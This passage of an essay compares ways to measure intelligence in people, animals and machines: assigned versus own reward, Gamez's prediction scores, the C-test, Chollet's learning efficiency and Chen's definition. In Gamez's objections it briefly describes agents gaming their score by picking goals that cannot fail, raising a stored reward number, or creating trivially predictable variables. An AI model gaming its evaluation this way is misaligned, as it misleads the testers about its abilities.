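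If Ada collects every point on offer, we know that she is very good at pursuing a goal somebody else gave her. To conclude that she is also good at pursuing her own goals, we have to assume that the ability carries over. There is some evidence for this in people. In a study published in 2001, Lawrence Whalley and Ian Deary followed up people who had taken an intelligence test at school in Aberdeen in 1932, at the age of 11. Those who scored 15 points lower than others were only about 79% as likely to be alive at 76. Most people want a long life, and nobody gave them that goal as part of the test. But higher scorers may also have had healthier homes or safer jobs, so the link doesn't show that they were better at getting what they wanted.

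The assumption is much harder to check for a wild crow. A crow might leave a puzzle box full of mealworms to chase a rival away from its nest. The tester would record a failure, even if its chicks matter more to the crow than the mealworms.

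## Can intelligence be measured without any reward?

The crow that left the puzzle box may have known how to open it. If a tester could score what the crow knew instead of what it collected, it wouldn't matter whether the crow wanted mealworms. In *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the computer scientist David Gamez proposed measuring the intelligence of people, animals and machines by scoring their predictions. Most of his objections to scoring rewards apply to own reward but not to assigned reward.

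### Beer, breakthroughs and a heavy rock

Many of the things people want take little intelligence to get. Gamez's examples are drinking beer and watching Netflix, which he considers very rewarding but almost unrelated to IQ. A man who wants nothing else can get nearly everything he wants, so a score based on his own reward would put him near the top. In a test with assigned rewards, he gets points for drinking beer only if the tester chooses to reward it. Legg and Hutter's formula gives a lot of weight to simple environments, where rewards may be just as easy to get, but rewards that everyone gets don't affect the ranking.

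Gamez also thinks more intelligent people choose harder goals and often end up with less reward. A physicist who wants to make a great discovery will probably fail, while her brother, who wants to watch every James Bond film, will probably succeed. Gamez offers no data on how often this happens, and intelligent people may also be better at getting things nearly everyone wants, such as a decent income. Giving extra credit for hard goals would mean deciding how much more credit a discovery earns than watching the films. A test avoids this by giving both people the same goal.

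A machine could choose goals that guarantee it some success. Gamez imagines an environment that consists of a single digit, which switches at random between 0 and 1. An agent could adopt every possible pattern for the next 1,000 steps as a goal, and it would be certain to achieve one of them without doing anything. A program that stores its reward as a number might also just increase the number. Both tricks require the agent to control its own reward, so a tester can prevent them by choosing the goal and keeping the score where the agent can't reach it.

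The objection about strength is that reward can depend on an agent's body as well as its intelligence. Suppose two agents both want to move a heavy rock 50 metres, and both work out how to do it, but only one is strong enough. The strong one gets the reward, although the other is just as clever. This can't happen in Legg and Hutter's formula, where an agent is only a rule for choosing actions and the same action has the same effect whoever chooses it. But it can easily happen in a real test with assigned rewards, because real subjects have bodies. A tester can fix this by replacing the rock with a lever that both subjects can push, but no such fix is available when we score somebody's life, where inherited money can help as much as physical strength.

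Gamez also argues that a computer has no real rewards, because "reward" and "punishment" are just names that people give to its variables. People do choose the names, but a reinforcement-learning program repeats actions that raised one variable and avoids actions that raised the other, whatever the variables are called. The learning rule creates this difference, and a tester can see its effects in the program's behavior.

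### Scoring predictions

Gamez instead scores an agent on how accurately it predicts its own future internal states, such as what its sensors will register next, and ignores what the agent wants. He chose internal states because different agents sense different things. In the same room, a dog smells things that a person can't, the person sees colours that the dog can't, and a Khepera, a small wheeled robot, senses only its distance from objects at its own height. It would be unfair to score the person on predicting those smells or the dog on predicting those colours.

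The 2021 version of the calculation has four steps:

1. Put the agent in every situation that it can tell apart from the others, or in a representative sample of them.
2. Compare the probabilities p that the agent predicts with the probabilities q that actually occur. The match between them is 1 − H, where H = √(½ Σ(√p − √q)²). H is called the Hellinger distance. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a complete mismatch.
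3. Add up the matches and multiply the total by K/L, where L is the length of the agent's predictions written out in full and K is their length after compression. Repetitive predictions compress well, so they earn less.
4. For several environments, add the scores together. Then multiply by the complexity of all the environments described together, divided by the sum of their separate complexities.

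Suppose an agent in a maze of ten squares predicts, for each square, whether moving forward will hit a wall. Each prediction has one right answer. If the agent gives it a probability of 0.9, then H = √(½[(0.949 − 1)² + (0.316 − 0)²]) = 0.23, and the match is 0.77. Here are three stages of learning, with K/L set at 0.5 throughout.

| Probability the agent gives the right answer | Match per square | Total match | Score |
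|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no experience) | 0.46 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 7.7 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 5 |

An agent that also learned an exact copy of this maze would get 5 for each, but the factor in the last step would be about one half, so its total would still be 5. If the second maze were completely different, the total would be close to 10.

The agent in the first row knows nothing and still scores 2.3. Gamez suggests subtracting a random guesser's score, although he is unsure what to do about an agent that does worse than guessing and so has negative intelligence.

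Multiplying by K/L can also rank a worse agent above one that is always right. If the maze is very regular, perfect predictions will be regular too, and K/L might fall to 0.3, which gives the best agent a score of 3. An agent whose confidence varies around 0.9 for no good reason makes predictions that are harder to compress. If its K/L stays at 0.5, it scores 3.9.

Gamez calls this score crystallised intelligence, psychologists' term for stored knowledge and skills. He defines fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, as the rate at which the score changes. If the agent takes 100 moves to raise its score from 2.3 to 3.9, its fluid intelligence is 0.016 per move. Once it knows the maze perfectly, its fluid intelligence in that maze is zero, so a tester would have to keep finding new mazes.

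### A maze and a time series

Gamez tried the measure on a simulated agent in mazes made of walls, empty squares and squares containing a reward. The agent could turn or jump forward. Its sensors detected what was in its own square and in the squares ahead, to the left and to the right. At first it treated every result of a move as equally likely. To find the correct probabilities, Gamez's program switched off the agent's learning and had it try every possible movement in every location. It then switched learning back on and tracked both kinds of intelligence as the agent explored. The agent gained nothing by reaching a reward and only had to predict rewards as it did the other contents of the maze.

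Gamez (2025), in *P*, measures intelligence by adding up the accuracy of an agent's predictions in its normal environment, taking into account the complexity of both the predictions and the environment it perceives. He tested the measure on an agent in a virtual maze and on another that predicted time-series data (values recorded in sequence, such as daily temperatures), and concludes that it worked for both. He hopes eventually to rank humans, animals and AI systems on a single ratio scale, on which a score of 10 would mean twice as much intelligence as a score of 5.

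These experiments show that the calculation is practical for small programs, but they are far from producing that ranking. In a program, a researcher knows which variables hold the predictions and can read them directly.

### Predictions that can't fail

Some of Gamez's objections to reward also apply to prediction. An agent that can choose easy goals can also choose easy predictions. As Gamez recognises, a system could create thousands of variables that go up by 1 at every step and predict them all perfectly. Each variable adds very little after the adjustment for complexity, but the system can predict them in every environment, so its total could still be large. He suggests giving less weight to predictions about variables that have little connection with the environment. This would deal with these counting variables, but someone would have to choose how to measure the connection.

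Measuring prediction instead of reward gives an unfair advantage to good senses, much as measuring reward gives one to strong arms. A person or a dog can follow a ball bouncing around a room and predict its path. The Khepera detects the ball only when it passes in front of a sensor, so it can hardly predict the path. Gamez accepts that systems with more sensors will score higher. By the same reasoning, someone who went blind would become less intelligent, which seems just as wrong as giving extra credit for strength.

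An observer also has to decide which physical states count as predictions. In a brain, these could be the activity of single neurons, groups of neurons or electromagnetic waves. Gamez admits that the score depends on this choice and that no fact independent of the observer settles it. He thinks we may have to accept a reasonable choice. Someone who infers rewards could give the same reply, since most people would agree that Priya plays chess to win.

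*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* offers a way to avoid looking inside the agent. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) defines a quantity called bi-predictability from what an agent observes (S), what it does (A) and what happens next (S′):

P = MI(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)].

H here is entropy, the uncertainty about something in bits, not the Hellinger distance. A fair coin toss has an H of 1. MI is mutual information, here the number of bits that S and A together reveal about S′. Suppose a woman sees a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off, and tosses a coin to decide whether to press the switch. The lamp's earlier state and her action together determine whether it ends up on, so P = 1/(1 + 1 + 1), or 1/3. If nobody touches the lamp and it stays as it was, the action has no uncertainty, and P = 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2. The lamp on its own scores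 higher than the lamp with a person, so P can't rank agents by intelligence without some further condition. It can separate the woman's contribution from the lamp's, though. When she uses the switch, the lamp's earlier state alone reveals nothing about its later state, and her action supplies the whole bit.

### What does the crow expect?

Nobody can read a crow's predictions from its neurons the way Gamez reads variables, so a tester would have to infer them from what the crow does. If a crow flies to a litter bin every day at noon, it may expect to find food there, or it may like sitting on the bin. We can conclude that it predicts food only if we assume that it wants food. Alice's poker hand presents the same difficulty.

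Surprise is better evidence because it depends less on what the animal wants. Babies and some animals look longer at events that seem to break the rules, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. *On the universal definition of intelligence* points out that researchers can measure people's brain responses to unexpected events or ask them for a prediction. But an animal might also look longer at something it likes, and a person might give a careless answer. A researcher could pay people for accurate predictions, but that would bring back an assigned reward.

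*Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) looks at the complexity of animals' choices. In the experiment it analyses, each animal played against several competitors. If an animal kept winning while its choices became simpler than its competitor's, it had probably worked out how the competitor behaved. The paper suggests ranking animals by how far the two levels of complexity diverge, and on this basis identifies two animals as among the fastest learners and two others as slow. This avoids having to measure how much each animal wanted to win, but the simple choices are a sign of learning only because they earned rewards. An animal that had lost interest and kept going left would also make very simple choices.

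### Letters in a row

In the C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo developed in the late 1990s, people reveal their predictions by continuing a sequence of letters. One of the easier sequences is a, d, g, j, which continues with m because each letter is three places after the last. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which continues with g. It alternates between letters that go backwards one at a time (a, z, y, x) and letters that go forwards two at a time (a, c, e, g).

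Finding the next letter means finding a short description of the sequence, which is also how a computer compresses a file. According to *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013), Hernández-Orallo and his colleague Neus Minaya-Collado therefore described intelligence as the ability to compress, although they thought this idea needed further development. Hernández-Orallo measured the difficulty of each sequence by the length of its shortest description, using a computable version of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts how long the description takes to run.

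A tester can therefore calculate how hard a question is before anyone has tried it, whereas the makers of ordinary IQ tests have to try their questions on people first. When Hernández-Orallo gave the C-test to a few dozen people, they solved fewer sequences as the calculated difficulty rose, and those who did well also tended to do well on an ordinary IQ test. This is good evidence that the calculation captures something about human reasoning, although the group was small.

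It is weaker evidence that the test would work for machines. In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that scored about as well as an average person on several IQ tests, which include many questions of this kind. The program could do almost nothing else. Continuing a list of letters also doesn't require anyone to explore, plan or deal with the results of their own actions, which is partly why Hernández-Orallo and Dowe later went back to rewards for their anytime test. The C-test also works only if people want to give the right answer, so it still has the problem of the bored twelve-year-old.

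### How quickly somebody learns

In 2019, François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which someone acquires new skills. He objected to scoring skill alone because a developer can buy skill at almost any task with enough data and practice. Leaving out some details, a task on which the subject reaches the required level of skill contributes

difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

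to the score, and the score averages these contributions over many tasks. Suppose a child and a program reach the same level at a new board game. The child starts with 200 units of relevant knowledge and needs 300 units of practice, while the program starts with 100 and needs 9,900. If the game requires both to generalise equally far from what they have seen, the child scores 20 times as much.

This division is hard to do for real subjects because nobody knows how to measure what a child brings to a game, including what she inherited from her ancestors. Chollet therefore designed puzzles that need only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count. ARC-AGI-3 is a later test in the same series. He wanted to compare machines specifically with human intelligence, so his approach wouldn't help Pierre compare a crow with a rat.

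*On the universal definition of intelligence*, by Joseph Chen, raises two objections to this kind of measure. The first is that children learn faster than adults, so the measure would imply that intelligence declines with age. This is less absurd than it sounds, because adults do get worse at solving unfamiliar problems, even as their knowledge grows. The second objection is more serious. Chen asks whether a student who quickly learns 90% of a subject and then slows down is more intelligent than one who starts slowly but overtakes her near the end. Chollet's formula can rank the two students once the tester fixes the level of skill that counts as success, but a different level could reverse the ranking.

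Chollet's measure also keeps the assigned reward, such as winning a board game or finding the right answer to a puzzle. He changed how testers use the result, but his measure still requires one.

### Taking the umbrella

Chen compares six ways to define intelligence: doing well on IQ tests, solving complex problems, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently and predicting accurately. He judges them by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's four standards for turning an everyday idea into a scientific one. The scientific version should be close to the everyday idea, exact, useful for research and simple.

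Reward is a very simple measure, but Chen thinks it is too far from what people mean by intelligence. If a scorer checks the reward at every step, a child who eats one marshmallow immediately looks cleverer than a child who waits to get two. If the scorer checks only at the end, the patient child scores higher, but we can't tell whether she planned it or was lucky. Neither problem matters much for Legg and Hutter's formula, because waiting earns more over time and luck averages out across environments.

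His objection to comparing people with machines is stronger. A program plays a puzzle game only for the score, while a person may give up some points to enjoy the game more. Comparing their scores is therefore unfair, but we also can't compare the person's enjoyment with a number in a program.

Chen considers a theory that would make prediction the reward. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, living things act to keep surprise low. Critics reply that the best way to avoid surprise would be to sit in a dark, empty room forever, which people don't do. Evolution may have inclined us to leave such rooms, but Chen doesn't consider this established. If evolution did, we would need to know what else it inclined us to want.

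Chen prefers prediction to the other five definitions, but he doesn't think it is enough. If two people correctly predict rain and only one takes an umbrella, a measure of prediction gives them the same score. It would also count a weather-forecasting system as intelligent. He therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately "and to benefit from that prediction".

Adding benefit makes the definition more plausible, but it also raises Pierre's question again. Chen gives the example of an animal that licks its wound, which looks intelligent to someone who thinks licking helps wounds heal and unintelligent to someone who thinks it causes infection. Research on wounds could settle that disagreement. But Chen also says that pursuing profit is intelligent for someone who believes that money brings happiness. And the person without the umbrella may like getting wet.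 To score Ada by this definition, we would need to know what she believes and wants.

### Does prediction need a purpose?

Legg and Hutter allow that an agent could be intelligent in an abstract sense without any goal, but they argue that nobody could observe its intelligence and that it would make no practical difference. The argument is strong for the crow, because a tester who wants to know whether it understands the puzzle box needs it to open the box, which it will do only for something it wants. The argument is much weaker for Gamez's maze agent, because Gamez could read its predictions whether or not it moved.

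However, a scorer can't tell from the predictions alone which ones matter. A man who could predict where every raindrop would land on his window would make a huge number of accurate, complicated predictions. Gamez's measure would give him a very high score even if he couldn't predict that he would starve without food. If we want predictions about food to count for more than predictions about raindrops, we need a standard of success.

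The same is true of measures of search. In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) divide the effort a random walk would take by the effort an organism's search takes, then take the base-10 logarithm. If a cell reaches a source of sugar in 100 steps and a random walk would take 10,000, the cell scores 2. The formula contains no reward, but someone must decide that the cell was looking for sugar. If it was escaping from an acid and came across the sugar by accident, a score of 2 would be wrong.

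An agent may be able to act purposefully without maximising a reward. Ortega's *Universal AI as Imitation* describes an agent that forms explanations of how outcomes depend on actions, predicts which action comes next, and chooses its actions with the probabilities it predicts. If such an agent had learned from records of good cooks, it could make dinner without receiving a score for its progress. This is a good argument against the view that all purposeful behaviour requires a reward inside the agent. It doesn't help a tester compare the agent's cooking with another agent's, because the tester still has to decide what counts as a good dinner.

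Goertzel (2012), in *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, doubts that either prediction or reward applies to every kind of mind. He accepts that both are closely tied to intelligence in people and animals, but suggests that a mind far beyond ours might not experience time as linear, in which case predicting the future might matter less to it. He calls this speculation, and it doesn't identify anything a tester could measure.
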